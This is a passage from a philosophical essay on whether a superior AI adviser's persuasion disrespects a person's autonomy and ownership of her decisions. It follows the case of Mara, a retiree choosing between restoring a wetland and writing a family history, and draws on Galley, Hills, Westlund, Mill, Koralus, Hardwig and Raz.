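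Her advice could also have some of the other features on the list. It pushes Bertha to start deliberating sooner than she wanted to, so it interferes with her choice of when to decide as well as what to decide. It implies that she could not have worked out the answer herself. It could also harm her, because she might follow it and realise too late that she would have preferred the other option, and that she would have known this if she had thought the matter through herself.

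Advice can come too late as well as too early. Once Bertha has booked an appointment or told her partner that they are going to have a child, anyone who argues against her choice implies that she has already chosen badly. Mitchell and Douglas think this is more disrespectful than implying that she might choose badly.

In another version, Alice is an internet celebrity whom Bertha follows and thinks of almost as a friend. Bertha wants to reflect before she consults anyone. But her online activity matches the profile of someone considering an abortion, so an algorithm fills her feed with Alice's videos on the subject. The algorithm selects videos for relevance, regardless of whether Alice has any standing to advise her. An AI adviser that read Mara's messages could make the same mistake if it inferred that she had a decision to make and argued for an answer before she had raised the question.

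### Marshall on political persuasion

Marshall, in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, argues that persuasion can be disrespectful even when the persuader doesn't have a low opinion of the listener. He assumes that people maintain many of their political beliefs largely for personal reasons, such as staying close to their friends, and that they regard those beliefs as a sign of their own good judgment. A persuader then has three options. Ignoring the personal reasons is insensitive. Pointing them out is uncivil, because it tells the listener that she doesn't really hold the belief because of the evidence. Quietly using them to make the message more effective is manipulative.

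Marshall's example of quiet use is a method in which canvassers listen to voters without judging them and exchange personal stories with them, which lowers the voters' defences. Conversations of about ten minutes have shifted opinions by several percentage points for several months. Marshall thinks there is a presumption against trying to persuade people, but that other considerations can outweigh it. He also thinks that even a justified persuader may owe the listener something afterwards, such as an apology.

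Mara's attachment to the family history could work in the same way. Suppose it keeps her close to her cousins, and she is proud of having thought the plan through. An adviser that talked only about the marsh would ignore this, and one that told her she mainly wanted to please her cousins would humiliate her. A superior adviser would be especially good at a third option, working the cousins into its plan for the wetland without saying why. It could avoid much of the difficulty by asking her what the history means to her before arguing for anything, as long as it was open about how it used her answer.

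### Galley's reply

Galley argues that withholding reasons can be just as paternalistic as giving them. In his example, David, a professor on his way to give a lecture on vaccine misinformation, stops at a diner and talks to Rebecca, a pregnant waitress. She plans to refuse all vaccines for her child because she believes that the government has falsified the science. David has his argument ready, but he decides that she is a lost cause and says nothing. Galley thinks this is paternalistic. David withholds his reasons because he distrusts her capacity to engage with them, and he substitutes his estimate of her competence for her own.

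David does not interfere with Rebecca, but Galley, like Cholbi, thinks omissions can be paternalistic. He uses Seana Shiffrin's example of someone who refuses to help a friend with a carpentry project because she thinks he ought to learn to work independently. She respects his judgment if she gives him her reasons and persuades him, but substitutes her own if she just refuses.

Galley adds that everyone who tries to persuade must distrust the listener's judgment a little. David would have no reason to argue with Rebecca if he trusted her judgment either completely or not at all. He ought to assume that she has made a particular mistake, such as relying on bad sources, and that she could correct it. Galley also accepts many other reasons for keeping quiet, such as that the diner is full or that David does not know the evidence well enough.

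On this view, each of Tsai's conditions is a matter of degree. Peter would have done little wrong if he had thought that Claire might have missed one useful article, mentioned it modestly and listened to her reply. Galley puts much of the blame on Peter's refusal to listen. Like Agnes with Olivia, Peter expects Claire to take his reasons seriously but will not consider hers. Galley says such persuaders have an "authoritative air". They roughly tell the other person that she may decide for herself, but that she will see they are right. Galley contrasts this with what Marshall calls rationality respect, which requires people to offer each other reasons and be open to learning from each other.

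Galley is right that distrust alone does not make persuasion disrespectful, since respectful persuaders feel some distrust too. His reply is less successful against the charge of intrusion. Suppose Peter is entirely willing to hear Claire's objections but still turns up on the first evening with all his evidence. She can argue back and may even win, but she will have spent the evening on the considerations he chose, and she may never find out which ones she would have come up with herself.

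### When a low estimate is accurate

It is easy to sympathise with Claire because Peter may well be wrong about her. Mara's adviser would probably be right about Mara. It knows that it reasons better than she does about hydrology, about what people regret after they retire, and perhaps about what she would enjoy. An accurate estimate of her reasoning is less obviously an insult.

Merely holding the estimate seems harmless, as it is for Fleisje's doctors. *Paternalism at a Distance (2024)* similarly argues that a state does not diminish a citizen's moral status by acting on a justified negative judgment about her rational capacities. But its defence of state paternalism relies partly on the distance between the state and the citizen. General laws carry less risk of stigmatising anyone, and they avoid a troubling dynamic that can arise between two individuals. An adviser that talks to Mara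 every day and remembers all her abandoned projects does not have this distance.

The adviser does have an excuse that Peter lacks, because its low estimate of Mara is only comparative. A chess champion who expects to beat you need not think you play badly. Similarly, the adviser can believe that it reasons better than Mara and that she is a competent adult. Peter, by contrast, thinks Claire falls short of what she needs to run her own life. David's distrust singles Rebecca out, since he is happy to give the same argument to his lecture audience.

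Telling someone your estimate of them can be insulting even when it is accurate. Marshall gives the example of someone who thinks his outdated outfit shows good taste. It would be needlessly rude to tell him that he chose it because he is cheap, even if this is true. It would be similarly rude for the adviser to tell Mara, without being asked, how often she misjudges things.

The problem is more serious if the adviser thinks that being right entitles it to decide. In an example from *Identity Threat*, Tina judges that she is better than Ursula at choosing an educational path, and substitutes her own judgment for Ursula's. Ursula may well concede that Tina is better equipped to make such choices, but she is unlikely to concede that Tina is her "moral superior", with a right to guide choices that primarily concern Ursula. Cholbi thinks all paternalists do what Tina did. So Mara's adviser can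 rightly believe that it would choose better than she would, as long as it leaves the choice to her. Leaving the choice to her is hard for an adviser that wins nearly every argument, because it can often settle a question just by raising it.

### Speaking and staying silent

Suppose Mara mentions, without asking for advice, that she is about to start on the family history, and the adviser thinks the wetland would be much better for her. If it argues for the wetland, it suggests that she has overlooked something important about her own life. If it says nothing because it doubts she could follow the argument, it treats her as David treated Rebecca. Either way, it seems to place itself above her.

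But the adviser might have a better reason for keeping quiet, namely that she is still thinking and the decision is hers. This reason would hold however well she reasoned. Peter could have waited two weeks without doubting Claire at all. The adviser might also have a better reason for speaking. If the drained land were about to go to a developer, the adviser could tell her so without implying that she judged anything poorly, because she could not have been expected to know.

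The adviser could also tell Mara that it has a suggestion and ask whether she would like to hear it. She could then refuse, which should satisfy Davis. However, once she knows that a much better reasoner has seen something she has missed, she may find it hard to carry on with her plan without worrying. Mitchell and Douglas point out that unwanted arguments can make people doubt their general ability to make good decisions, and repeated offers of arguments could probably do the same. The adviser would do better to ask her once, early on, which kinds of decision she wants unrequested advice about.

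### What Mara can teach the adviser

Galley wants a persuader to be open to learning from the other person. Peter could easily have been open in this way, since Claire knows much more than he does about why she might want to study philosophy. Mara's adviser may have nothing to learn from her about marshes and may have foreseen every objection she could make. It can still listen and change its recommendation if she finds a mistake. A mathematics professor does this in good faith when she reads a first-year student's objection to a proof, even though she expects the objection to fail. But the more certain the adviser is in advance, the less its openness is worth, and Mara might reasonably feel that it is humouring her.

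Galley makes an exception for justified expertise. A botanist may speak with authority about how plants respond to heavy metals and need not treat a layman's theory as equal to her own. Galley is more suspicious of authority over what he calls identity-constituting beliefs, which concern matters that shape who a person is, such as morality, family and career. Mara's question involves both kinds of belief. How fast a marsh recovers is a question for experts, but whether she should spend ten years on the marsh or on her grandmother's letters depends heavily on facts about her. The adviser can hardly find out what she feels when she reads the letters except from her.

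An adviser with years of Mara's messages might be able to predict her feelings better than she can. But Mara settles part of what would make a life good for her, as well as supplying evidence about it. If she decides that she cares more about the history than about being happy outdoors, she isn't making a forecast that the adviser could correct.

Real reciprocity seems possible on this part of the question. We can test for it by asking whether the adviser would have recommended something else if Mara had answered differently. Peter fails this test, and so does an adviser that asks about the letters and then gives the argument it had already prepared.

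### Invitation, timing, hedging and the right to leave

In the original case, Mara did ask her adviser how to spend the ten years. Her asking removes most of the intrusion. It also removes much of the insult, since answering a question does not imply that the asker could not have managed alone. But it does not affect the adviser's distrust.

An invitation covers only what the person understood when she gave it. Marshall imagines a man who thinks the moon landing was a hoax and sits in a public booth with a sign inviting people to change his mind. A skilled persuader dismantles his whole view of the world, ignoring how visibly this devastates him. The man consented to an argument, but he probably had no idea what he stood to lose. Similarly, Mara asked for advice, but she could not have known how persuasive several weeks of argument from a superior adviser would be. In Fleisje's terms, the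 adviser should have checked with her again before it moved from recommending to convincing.

Good timing deals with intrusion more thoroughly. If the adviser waits until Mara has thought about the question herself, she will have her own reasons to compare with the adviser's. Waiting also reduces the insult, because it suggests that the adviser expects her thinking to be worth something. But the adviser could easily wait too long, since Mara already had a plan when the conversation began. The adviser could argue freely against the family history if she was only considering it, but if she had interviewed half her relatives and promised them a book, arguing against it would come close to telling her that she had made a mistake.

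Tsai suggests that a persuader can hedge, or begin by acknowledging that the decision belongs to the listener. This addresses only the insult. Galley describes it as a way for Peter to mask his distrust, and Marshall warns that phrases such as "this is just my opinion" are often insincere. From a superior adviser they might also be misleading. An adviser that is almost sure the marsh will recover within a decade should say so. It can honestly hedge about what it does not know, such as whether Mara will still enjoy the work in the sixth year. However confident it is, it can also truthfully tell her that the choice is hers.

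The right to end the conversation limits an intrusion but does not undo it. Claire can walk out, but she cannot forget the salary figures. The right also does nothing about distrust and little about insult, and people do not always use it. The kidney-stone patient could have refused the spinal block, but Fleisje suggests that he may have found it easiest to give in, or wanted to please his doctor. Mara might feel the same way about an adviser that also looks after her health and savings. The right protects her much better if she knows that using it will leave her no worse off and that the adviser will not bring up the wetland again the next morning.

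None of these remedies removes the distrust, but Tsai's argument needs all three of his conditions, so it no longer applies once the adviser has removed either the insult or the intrusion. The adviser could still fail to respect Mara by misleading or harming her. But if its low estimate of her judgment is accurate, and it neither flaunts the estimate nor uses it as a reason to decide for her, it is hard to see how the estimate alone wrongs her.

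### Disrespect without loss of ownership

Tsai claims that intrusion can make a decision less fully one's own. This suggests that disrespectful persuasion also weakens the listener's ownership of the result, and sometimes it does. In the case where Bertha realises too late that she wanted the other option, her choice was less her own because Alice's arguments replaced the thinking that would have shown her what she wanted.

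But suppose Claire is furious with her father. She puts his papers in a drawer and spends three weeks talking to lawyers and philosophers. Then she reads the papers, finds the figures sound, and chooses law for reasons she has tested and can explain. Peter treated her like a child and owes her an apology, but the decision is her own, because she did the thinking he had tried to do for her. Mara's decision in version A would also be her own, even if the adviser had raised the wetland unasked, at a bad moment and in a condescending tone.

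Conversely, a person's view may not be her own even if nobody has wronged her. Galley describes a student, Jillian, who believes she should go to medical school only because her father has always believed it. He may have done nothing wrong. Perhaps he mentioned it at dinner when she was twelve and would have been glad to discuss it. Yet she has never thought about the question for herself, and it is hard to call the plan her own. An adviser that was perfectly courteous to Mara in version C could leave her in much the same position.

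## The case that an endorsement must be understood to be one's own

If someone asked Jillian, the student in Galley's example, what would be good about being a doctor, she could only report her father's opinion. Some philosophers would say that this is why the plan is not her own. Their argument can be applied to a superior adviser as follows:

1. A commitment is fully a person's own only if she holds it for reasons that she can see and defend.
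2. Someone who cannot evaluate an argument independently cannot see the reasons in it, or cannot defend them.
3. So if a person's endorsement rests on an argument that she cannot evaluate independently, it is not fully her own.

Alison Hills's work on moral understanding supports requiring a person to see her reasons, and Andrea Westlund's work on autonomy supports requiring her to be ready to defend them. But neither defends premise 1 in quite this form.

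### Hills on moral understanding

In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Hills describes Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but knows that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, she talks to a friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong. The friend is trustworthy and usually right, so Eleanor believes her. Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong. But Eleanor does not understand why it is wrong, because for that she would need to be able to:

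- follow someone else's explanation of why it is wrong;
- explain why in her own words;
- work out from the reasons that it is wrong;
- work out the right answer in a similar case, where the reasons are slightly different;
- give the right reasons, if she is told that it is wrong;
- give the right reasons in the similar case, if she is told the answer there.

This takes more than a good memory. If the friend had added that farms treat animals badly, Eleanor could repeat the explanation without knowing what to think about wild venison. Routley (2024) explains in *Are the problems of moral and aesthetic testimony a unified problem* that Hills objects to deference because it leaves a person without the understanding she needs for moral virtue and morally worthy action.

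Hills is writing about virtue, but one of her distinctions also applies to ownership. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* quotes her distinction between a person who is "her own moral compass" and one who merely has access to a compass. In version C, Mara is the second kind of person, though the compass she has access to is excellent.

Hills's list may be too intellectual. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* objects that the list cannot account for the importance of first-personal experience. Mara might learn more about whether the wetland suits her from one wet November on the marsh than from any explanation. Dishaw (2024) raises a different problem in *The Object of Moral Understanding*: a person can understand why something is so without grasping how it bears on what to do. In version B, Mara could explain why a restored marsh holds floodwater without seeing why this should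 matter to her next ten years.

### Why deference on such questions seems odd

Most people find Eleanor's behaviour strange before hearing any theory about it. In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), Sarah McGrath isolates what is strange. Suppose you and a friend have the same facts about the death penalty. You have thought about it carefully, and it seems permissible to you. Then you decide that it is wrong, solely because your friend says so. McGrath calls this pure moral deference, because you treat your friend as having purely moral information that you lack. It seems much odder than taking your friend's word for a street address. McGrath finds this oddness puzzling if there are moral facts, because some people would presumably know more of them than others, and it should then be normal to ask those people.

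Mara is asking what would be good for her, which is not a moral question in the ordinary sense. But Fletcher (2016) argues in *Moral Testimony* that deferring to others about one's own good is problematic in the same way as deferring to them about morality, and that the same is true of deferring to them about beauty.

Fletcher also points out that many apparent cases of pure deference are less pure than they look. In an example from Philip Nickel, a man wonders whether to lend money to a friend who is addicted to heroin. His mother tells him not to until the friend gets his life together, and he takes her advice. This seems fine to Fletcher, because the son probably knows that he and his mother care about the same things, so he can treat her verdict as evidence that the money would help the friend avoid facing his addiction. Similarly, if Mara knew that the adviser gave being outdoors, in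 company and useful the same weight as she does, she could treat its verdict as evidence that she would have these things at the marsh. It would be much odder for her to prefer the marsh with no idea what might be good about it.

This oddness is only weak evidence for premise 1, because it has other possible explanations. Fletcher notes that pure moral deference is extremely rare, and doubts that people avoid it because they believe it would deprive them of moral understanding. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* attributes the oddness to deferring to someone no better placed to judge than you are. If that is right, there may be nothing odd about deferring to a superior adviser. To support premise 1, we need to say what a person loses when she cannot defend her view, however reliable its source.

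### Mill on knowing one side of a case

Mill gives part of the answer in *On Liberty*: "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." A person may have good reasons that nobody has been able to refute. But if he cannot refute the reasons on the other side, or does not even know what they are, Mill thinks he has no ground for preferring either opinion. Mara is in this position in version B.

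The adviser could not fix this just by adding a summary of the case for the family history. Mill says one must hear opposing arguments from people who believe them and defend them in earnest, not just from one's own teachers, who present them together with refutations. Mara should therefore talk to someone who has spent ten years on a family history and is glad of it. Mill makes an exception for mathematics, where he thinks there is nothing to be said for the wrong side, but there is a lot to be said for writing about one's family.

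Mill also thought that people who never have to defend an opinion forget its grounds and, eventually, most of its meaning. They still hold it, but as a "dead dogma" that doesn't affect how they think or feel. This point bears more closely on ownership, since a person can hardly govern her life by a value that has become an empty phrase to her.

### Westlund's deferential wife

Westlund starts from Thomas Hill's character the Deferential Wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. She tends not to form interests of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* explains that her deference seems to be autonomous on Frankfurt's account, because she identifies with it wholeheartedly. Many readers find it hard to accept that such deference is autonomous.

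In *Selflessness and Responsibility for Self* (2003), Westlund imagines a friend asking a wife why she has agreed to move to Minneapolis. The wife says that it is a great career opportunity for her husband and that she is sure he has thought it through. When her friend presses her, she says she just wants him to have what he wants (quoted in Jackson, *Phenomenology of Autonomy in Westlund and Wheelis*, 2018). Westlund calls this deep deference. All the wife's reasons lead back to her husband, including her reasons for deferring to him.

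The wife may be able to construct an argument, but she doesn't feel that she owes anyone an answer. Westlund (2011) writes in *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar* that a deeply deferential person hears every challenge to her commitments as "addressed through her to someone else". An autonomous person holds herself answerable, meaning that she feels a legitimate request for reasons as a demand on her.

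Westlund contrasts the wife with the Anti-Feminist, who also thinks that women should let their husbands make all the decisions (the pair is discussed in Lee 2022, *Dialogical Answerability and Autonomy Ascription*). The Anti-Feminist can explain that she belongs to a religious community whose creed she shares, and she is willing to argue about it, so Westlund counts her as autonomous even if her views are wrong. But the two women may not be so different. If the Anti-Feminist's only reason is that the Bible tells her to defer, she may just be deferring deeply to a book. Westlund replies that she is autonomous if she is willing to keep examining her position, wherever the conversation leads.

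Westlund's condition is weaker than premise 1. She requires a certain humility, which includes being open to the possibility that some of one's commitments will turn out to be indefensible, but she does not require a person to defend them successfully. A person can therefore fail the condition by being too confident in her arguments as well as by having none. Westlund also came to doubt that "ownership" was the best word for what she meant. In her 2011 reply, she accepts that a value can be part of a person's identity without being autonomous. Anyone who uses her work to support premise 1 should therefore take "her own" to mean roughly "hers to answer for" rather than "part of who she is".

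### The questions a friend might ask Mara

We can apply all this to Mara by imagining that she tells her friend Inge about her plan, and that Inge asks:

- What is good about restoring a wetland, and why is it better than writing the history?
- What is the best reason for writing the history anyway?
- Your brother has just retired too. Should he do the same?
- Someone flooded an old marsh up the coast fifteen years ago, and it is still mostly thistles. Why would yours be any different?
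- What would make you give it up?

In version A, Mara can answer most of these easily. For the first, she can give the reasons she has checked for herself. The best reason for the history is that two of her aunts are over ninety and won't be able to tell their stories for much longer. Her brother should not do it because he hates mud and has a bad back. She does not know about the thistles, but she knows what to ask the local ecologist and can tell whether the reply is any good. She would give the project up if the water kept draining away or if she came to dread the mornings.

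In version B, she does as well on the first question and may even sound more impressive, because she can explain the hydrology. On the second, she can only repeat what the adviser told her about the history, and on the third she has to guess which of its findings about retired people apply to her brother. When it comes to the thistles, she can repeat that marshes of this kind recover within a decade, but this is what Inge is questioning, and she cannot tell whether the other marsh is a special case or a sign that the argument is wrong.

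In version C, she answers the first question by saying that the adviser thinks it would be best for her and that the adviser is usually right. She would have to ask the adviser to answer the questions about her brother and the thistles. She can answer the last question, though, by saying she would give up the wetland if the adviser told her to.

Mara's ability to answer varies widely even within one version, so if that ability is what makes an endorsement hers, ownership must come in degrees. In version B, she might almost completely own her approval of outdoor work but hardly own her belief that this marsh is worth ten years of that work.

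Version B is the hardest to judge because Hills and Westlund might disagree about it. Mara lacks some of the abilities on Hills's list, since she cannot extend the argument to her brother or to the marsh up the coast. Whether she is answerable in Westlund's sense depends on what she does after Inge leaves. If she passes the question on to the adviser and reads its reply back to Inge, she is treating the question much as the wife treats the one about Minneapolis, as if it were really for someone else. But if she realises that her plan could be a mistake and drives up the coast to look at the thistles, she is holding herself answerable, even though she does not yet have an answer.

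They could also disagree about version C. Suppose Mara has thought hard about when to rely on the adviser and can defend the practice as well as the Anti-Feminist defends hers. Westlund could then count Mara's reliance as autonomous, and defenders of deference would say that this makes the resulting plan her own too. Hills would still say that Mara does not understand why the plan is good.

### Most commitments would fail

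Few people could defend their religion, their marriage or their choice of career against a clever critic, and many have never tried. The psychiatrist Allen Wheelis, whom Jackson discusses, observed that a kind man does not ponder becoming a sadist. If you asked him why he was kind, he might not know what to say, but it would be strange to conclude that his kindness was not his own. *Autonomy, Self-appraisal, and the Motive of Care* argues that no procedure of rational reflection makes a person autonomous, because undemanding tests of self-appraisal are refuted by counterexamples and more demanding ones exclude people who seem clearly autonomous. On this view, a person's autonomy depends on whether her actions flow from her substantive commitments.

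Westlund can accept part of this. She thinks most of us have some deeply held values that nobody has ever questioned, and that these can be autonomous, depending on how we would respond if someone did question them. By this standard the kind man's kindness can be his own, but so can Mara's endorsement of the wetland in version B, so long as she would take Inge's questions seriously. A defender of premise 1 cannot apply a lenient standard to the kind man and a strict one to Mara without explaining how their cases differ.

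Unlike Mara, the kind man has acted on his value thousands of times, and any of those occasions might have shown him that something was wrong with it. Mara's approval of the wetland is only a few weeks old and rests mostly on one argument, so how well she understands that argument matters more. If this is right, premise 1 is too strict for values a person has lived by for years, but more plausible for values she has just been persuaded to adopt.

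### People who cannot argue

Some people are bad at arguing or dislike it. Lee discusses Betty, a patient first described by the clinical ethicist Ingra Schellenberg. Betty refused a skin graft that might have saved her life, and she seemed to think her doctors were unreasonable to ask for reasons at all. Westlund concluded that Betty was in the grip of her independence and her opposition to authority rather than governing herself. Schellenberg worries that socially vulnerable people may be especially likely to find demands for reasons threatening.

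Westlund tries to accommodate this. A person needs to answer only critics whose relationship to her gives them a reason to ask. Inge, as an old friend, clearly has such a relationship with Mara, while a stranger on the bus does not. A person can also answer by thinking things over privately or by changing how she lives, so that a more articulate opponent does not overpower her.

The opposite mistake is to count someone as autonomous because she argues well. Lee warns that fluency can hide the influence of an oppressive upbringing, and the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry gives the similar example of a student who confidently defends the fashion industry's standards of beauty. A superior adviser makes this problem worse, because it could predict all of Inge's questions and prepare Mara for them. Mara could then give an excellent reply about the thistles without being any better able to judge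 whether it was true. So Inge would learn more by asking something the adviser was unlikely to have foreseen, or by watching what Mara does when she runs out of prepared answers.

Nomy Arpaly goes further in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), arguing that a person can act for good reasons that she would not recognise as reasons. Her best-known example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim to escape from slavery. Huck believes what he has been taught, that this is stealing. When he gets the chance to turn Jim in, he cannot do it, and he thinks of this as weakness. Arpaly argues that during their time together Huck has come to see Jim as a person, though he never puts it that way to himself. In her view, he helps Jim because he is responding to Jim's humanity, which is also what makes helping him right.

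Huck would fail a test like Inge's, because if she asked him to explain himself, he would say that he had done wrong. Yet his loyalty to Jim seems more truly his own than the principles he could recite. Premise 1 must therefore be wrong to require that a person be able to defend her reasons in words. We could instead require that she respond to the reasons themselves, whether or not she can state them. Mara would still fail in version C, because she is responding to the adviser's record and not to anything good about the wetland.

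Mara's wish to write the family history, which she is giving up, might be like Huck's loyalty to Jim. Perhaps she feels something when she reads her grandmother's letters that she has never managed to explain. If we judge ownership by which value she can argue for better, her concern for the wetland will count as more her own, because the adviser has supplied her with arguments for it. But she might be replacing a value that was deeply hers with one she merely knows how to defend. An adviser that cared about this would not conclude from her silence that she had no good reason to write the history.

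### Understanding that comes later

Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who try to acquire a value they do not yet fully grasp. One of her examples is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to come to love classical music. She can't yet say what is so good about it, since that is what she hopes to learn. If she had to understand the value before committing to it, she could never begin. Callard says the student acts on "proleptic" reasons, reasons she knows to be incomplete. They partly reflect what she cares about now, such as doing well in the class or pleasing a teacher she admires, and partly the love of music she is trying to acquire.

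Mara could be an aspirant even in version C. She might say to Inge, "I don't really see it yet, but I trust the adviser enough to try, and I want to find out what people see in this kind of work." This is a much better answer than "The adviser is usually right", because she treats her lack of understanding as something to work on. After two years of clearing ditches, she may be able to answer all of Inge's questions.

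Callard's account helps only if Mara knows that her grasp is incomplete and is trying to improve it. Jillian does neither when she plans to go to medical school. In version B, Mara may not know that anything is missing. The adviser could turn her into an aspirant just by telling her what she has not been able to check.

People also tend to find reasons for their commitments after making them. If Mara gives ten years to almost anything, she will probably come to like it, make friends through it and learn to explain why it matters. So if she later defends the wetland, that shows she has discovered its value only if she could also have discovered that it was not for her. She would be better able to discover that if she set a date for reconsidering, stayed in touch with her aunts and kept the family papers.

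### Advisers that aim at understanding

If understanding matters this much, perhaps the adviser should try to help Mara understand rather than get her to agree. Mill admired Socrates's method of questioning because it made people face the difficulties in what they believed.

Christoph Jäger makes a similar proposal about experts in general in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016). Some philosophers think that a recognised authority's judgment should replace our own reasons. Jäger replies that this is a bad way to gain understanding, because we need to keep our own reasons and see how they fit with what the authority tells us. His "Socratic authority" uses its superior knowledge to help others understand a subject. It would explain to Mara how marshes recover, ask her to predict what would happen if the ditches were deeper, and correct her when she was wrong.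 It could still tell her what it thought she should do, but it would not regard its work as finished when she agreed.

Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers apply the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2020). Their assistant has no moral code of its own to teach. It supplies facts, asks the user what she means, points out gaps in her logic and warns her about her biases. It might ask Mara what she means by a worthwhile decade, point out that she has given different answers on different days, and help her work out which one she believes, but it would not recommend either of her projects.

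Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, support this design. They distinguish relying on someone as an authority from being inspired by them. If Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining, she relies on him as an authority. If he points to the window, he only inspires her to look, and she sees the rain for herself. They think AI moral advisers should inspire in this sense, because people who merely follow advice may lose their skill at making moral judgments. Without the adviser, they will be no better at deciding than they were before. Mara would discover this if the adviser became unavailable in the third year, just as a flood broke her new embankment and a cousin offered to help with the history.

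But we cannot see everything for ourselves. Landes and colleagues acknowledge that a person's knowledge, patience and abilities limit inspiration. In version B, the adviser cannot show Mara what is behind the house by pointing out of the window.

Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, gives the most detailed account of how questions could help with this. Koralus thinks that human reason aims at *erotetic equilibrium*, from the Greek word for questioning. A judgment is in equilibrium if we would still make it, by our own lights, no matter which questions from an appropriate range we considered. Suppose you think that knowledge is justified true belief. Someone asks whether you would know it is noon if your watch said noon and it was noon, but the watch had stopped without your noticing. Most people conclude that you wouldn't, and they revise their view of knowledge. Koralus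 thinks the revised view is fully theirs, even though the question came from somebody else.

A judgment is in equilibrium if it would survive every question we could ask ourselves about it, even if we never ask them. So if Inge's question about the thistles would make Mara abandon the wetland, Mara's judgment in version B was not in equilibrium even before Inge spoke. But Koralus does not think we are answerable to every possible question. You can enjoy a dinner with friends without first making sure that no better dinner is taking place elsewhere, and Mara need not compare the wetland with every other way of spending ten years.

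Koralus's model for the adviser is a good philosophy tutor. Such a tutor makes sure the student has faced the main questions about a subject, and does not mind if she reaches a different conclusion. Often the student cannot tell what the tutor thinks. This adviser would ask Mara about failed restorations, her aunts' ages and what she expects to feel in the sixth year. If she could answer and still preferred the history, the adviser would have done its job.

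### Whether questions can steer

A skilled questioner can lead someone to very different conclusions by choosing which questions to ask. Suppose the adviser asks Mara when she last lost track of time, who was with her, and how many of her relatives have replied to her letters. These are fair questions, but if her honest answers are "in the garden", "my neighbours" and "three", she will start thinking about the marsh. If the adviser had instead asked who will remember her grandmother when she is gone, she would probably be thinking about the history. She might also be less guarded than she would be against an argument, because she gave the answers herself and the conclusion feels like her own.

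Koralus admits that questions can be used to manipulate people. He imagines a food delivery service that asks hurried customers whether they have seen what is most popular in their area. Some order it for fear of missing out, a reason they would not stand by if they had time to think. Koralus therefore requires the adviser to aim at equilibrium itself, not just to ask questions. But even an honest tutor steers the student a little. Koralus says the tutor's own view guides which questions the student explores, since the tutor will make sure to raise those that seem to favour it.

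How much this matters depends on whether the person can check her answers. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates asks an enslaved boy how to draw a square with twice the area of a given one. The boy suggests doubling the sides, then sees by counting that this quadruples the area. Eventually Socrates draws the diagonals himself and asks very leading questions until the boy finds the solution. The boy would probably never have thought of the diagonal, but he can count the triangles and see that the answer is right, so it does him little harm that Socrates knew the answer in advance. Even so, Socrates says that the boy's new opinions are like a dream, and that he will have knowledge only once someone has asked him the same things many times and in different ways.

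In version A, Mara is in much the same position as the boy. In version B, she can check her answers to the adviser's questions, but not whether it has asked the right ones. Koralus proposes drawing the questions from communities of people who know the subject and already broadly agree on what anyone should consider, and letting users control which communities their adviser draws on. Ecologists who restore marshes would surely include a question about thistles. The adviser could also invite Inge to add questions to the list, and tell Mara which way it leans after she has had a chance to form her own view.

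In version C, better questions would not be enough, because Mara could not answer them. The adviser would have to teach her some hydrology first, or suggest a project she could understand without it. The lessons could take a year, and the simpler project might be worse.

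## The case that trusting a better judge can be self-government

Mara may not want to spend a year learning hydrology, or to settle for a worse project because she can understand it. She could instead trust the adviser, as she does in version C. Some philosophers think this can be the most rational choice. If they are right, and if she decides for herself whom to trust and about what, her endorsement of the wetland might be her own even though she cannot follow the argument for it.

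### Believing what one cannot check

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, lists things he believes without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because of its carburettor. He could look into any one of them, but not all of them in one lifetime. He argues that these beliefs are still rational, because one person can have good reasons to believe that another person has good reasons for a belief. He has no evidence about lungs himself, but he has good reason to think that cancer researchers have done the work needed to know about them.

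This holds even when the layperson could never follow the evidence. Hardwig struggled with first-year calculus and doubts that he could ever understand the grounds for relativity, but it would be strange to call his belief in relativity irrational. If it were, people's beliefs would become less rational as their society learned more. Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone and many of whom would not know where a given number in the paper came from.

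He concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A layperson can raise objections, but she should let the expert judge them, and she may have to accept that an objection fails even though it still seems good to her. *Why Think for Yourself?* (Matheson 2022) describes a similar tension between thinking for oneself and caring about the truth, since thinking for oneself is typically not the best way to find the answer.

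Hardwig thinks an expert's superiority undermines a layperson's intellectual autonomy, and that a rational person puts up with the loss. He therefore does not claim that Mara would be autonomous in version C. *The Virtue of Epistemic Autonomy* rejects the underlying idea that an autonomous thinker is a maverick who relies on nobody. If autonomy doesn't require independence, Mara could defer and still be autonomous, but we need to explain how.

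### Authority as a service

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz explains when one person has legitimate authority over another through what he calls the normal justification thesis. Normally, A has authority over B if B would comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by accepting A's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. On this view, an authority serves the people who obey it. Mara already has reasons to look after her health, enjoy her days and be of use to her town. If the adviser can work out what these reasons support better than she can, she complies with them better by following its advice.

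Raz also holds that an authority's directive replaces the reasons it is based on, a relation philosophers call preemption. Suppose two people take a dispute to an arbitrator, who weighs their claims and decides. If they then weighed the decision against their original claims, they would count those claims twice, and there would have been little point in asking the arbitrator.

Linda Zagzebski extends this to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). She argues that an authority's belief gives me a reason to believe the same thing, and that this reason replaces my other reasons instead of adding to them. I must first judge conscientiously that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working it out myself. Her second test, whether the authority's view would survive my later reflection better than the view I would reach alone, suits Mara's question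 better. Both tests start from the person's own judgment about whom to trust, so on Zagzebski's account a self-governing person can defer to an authority.

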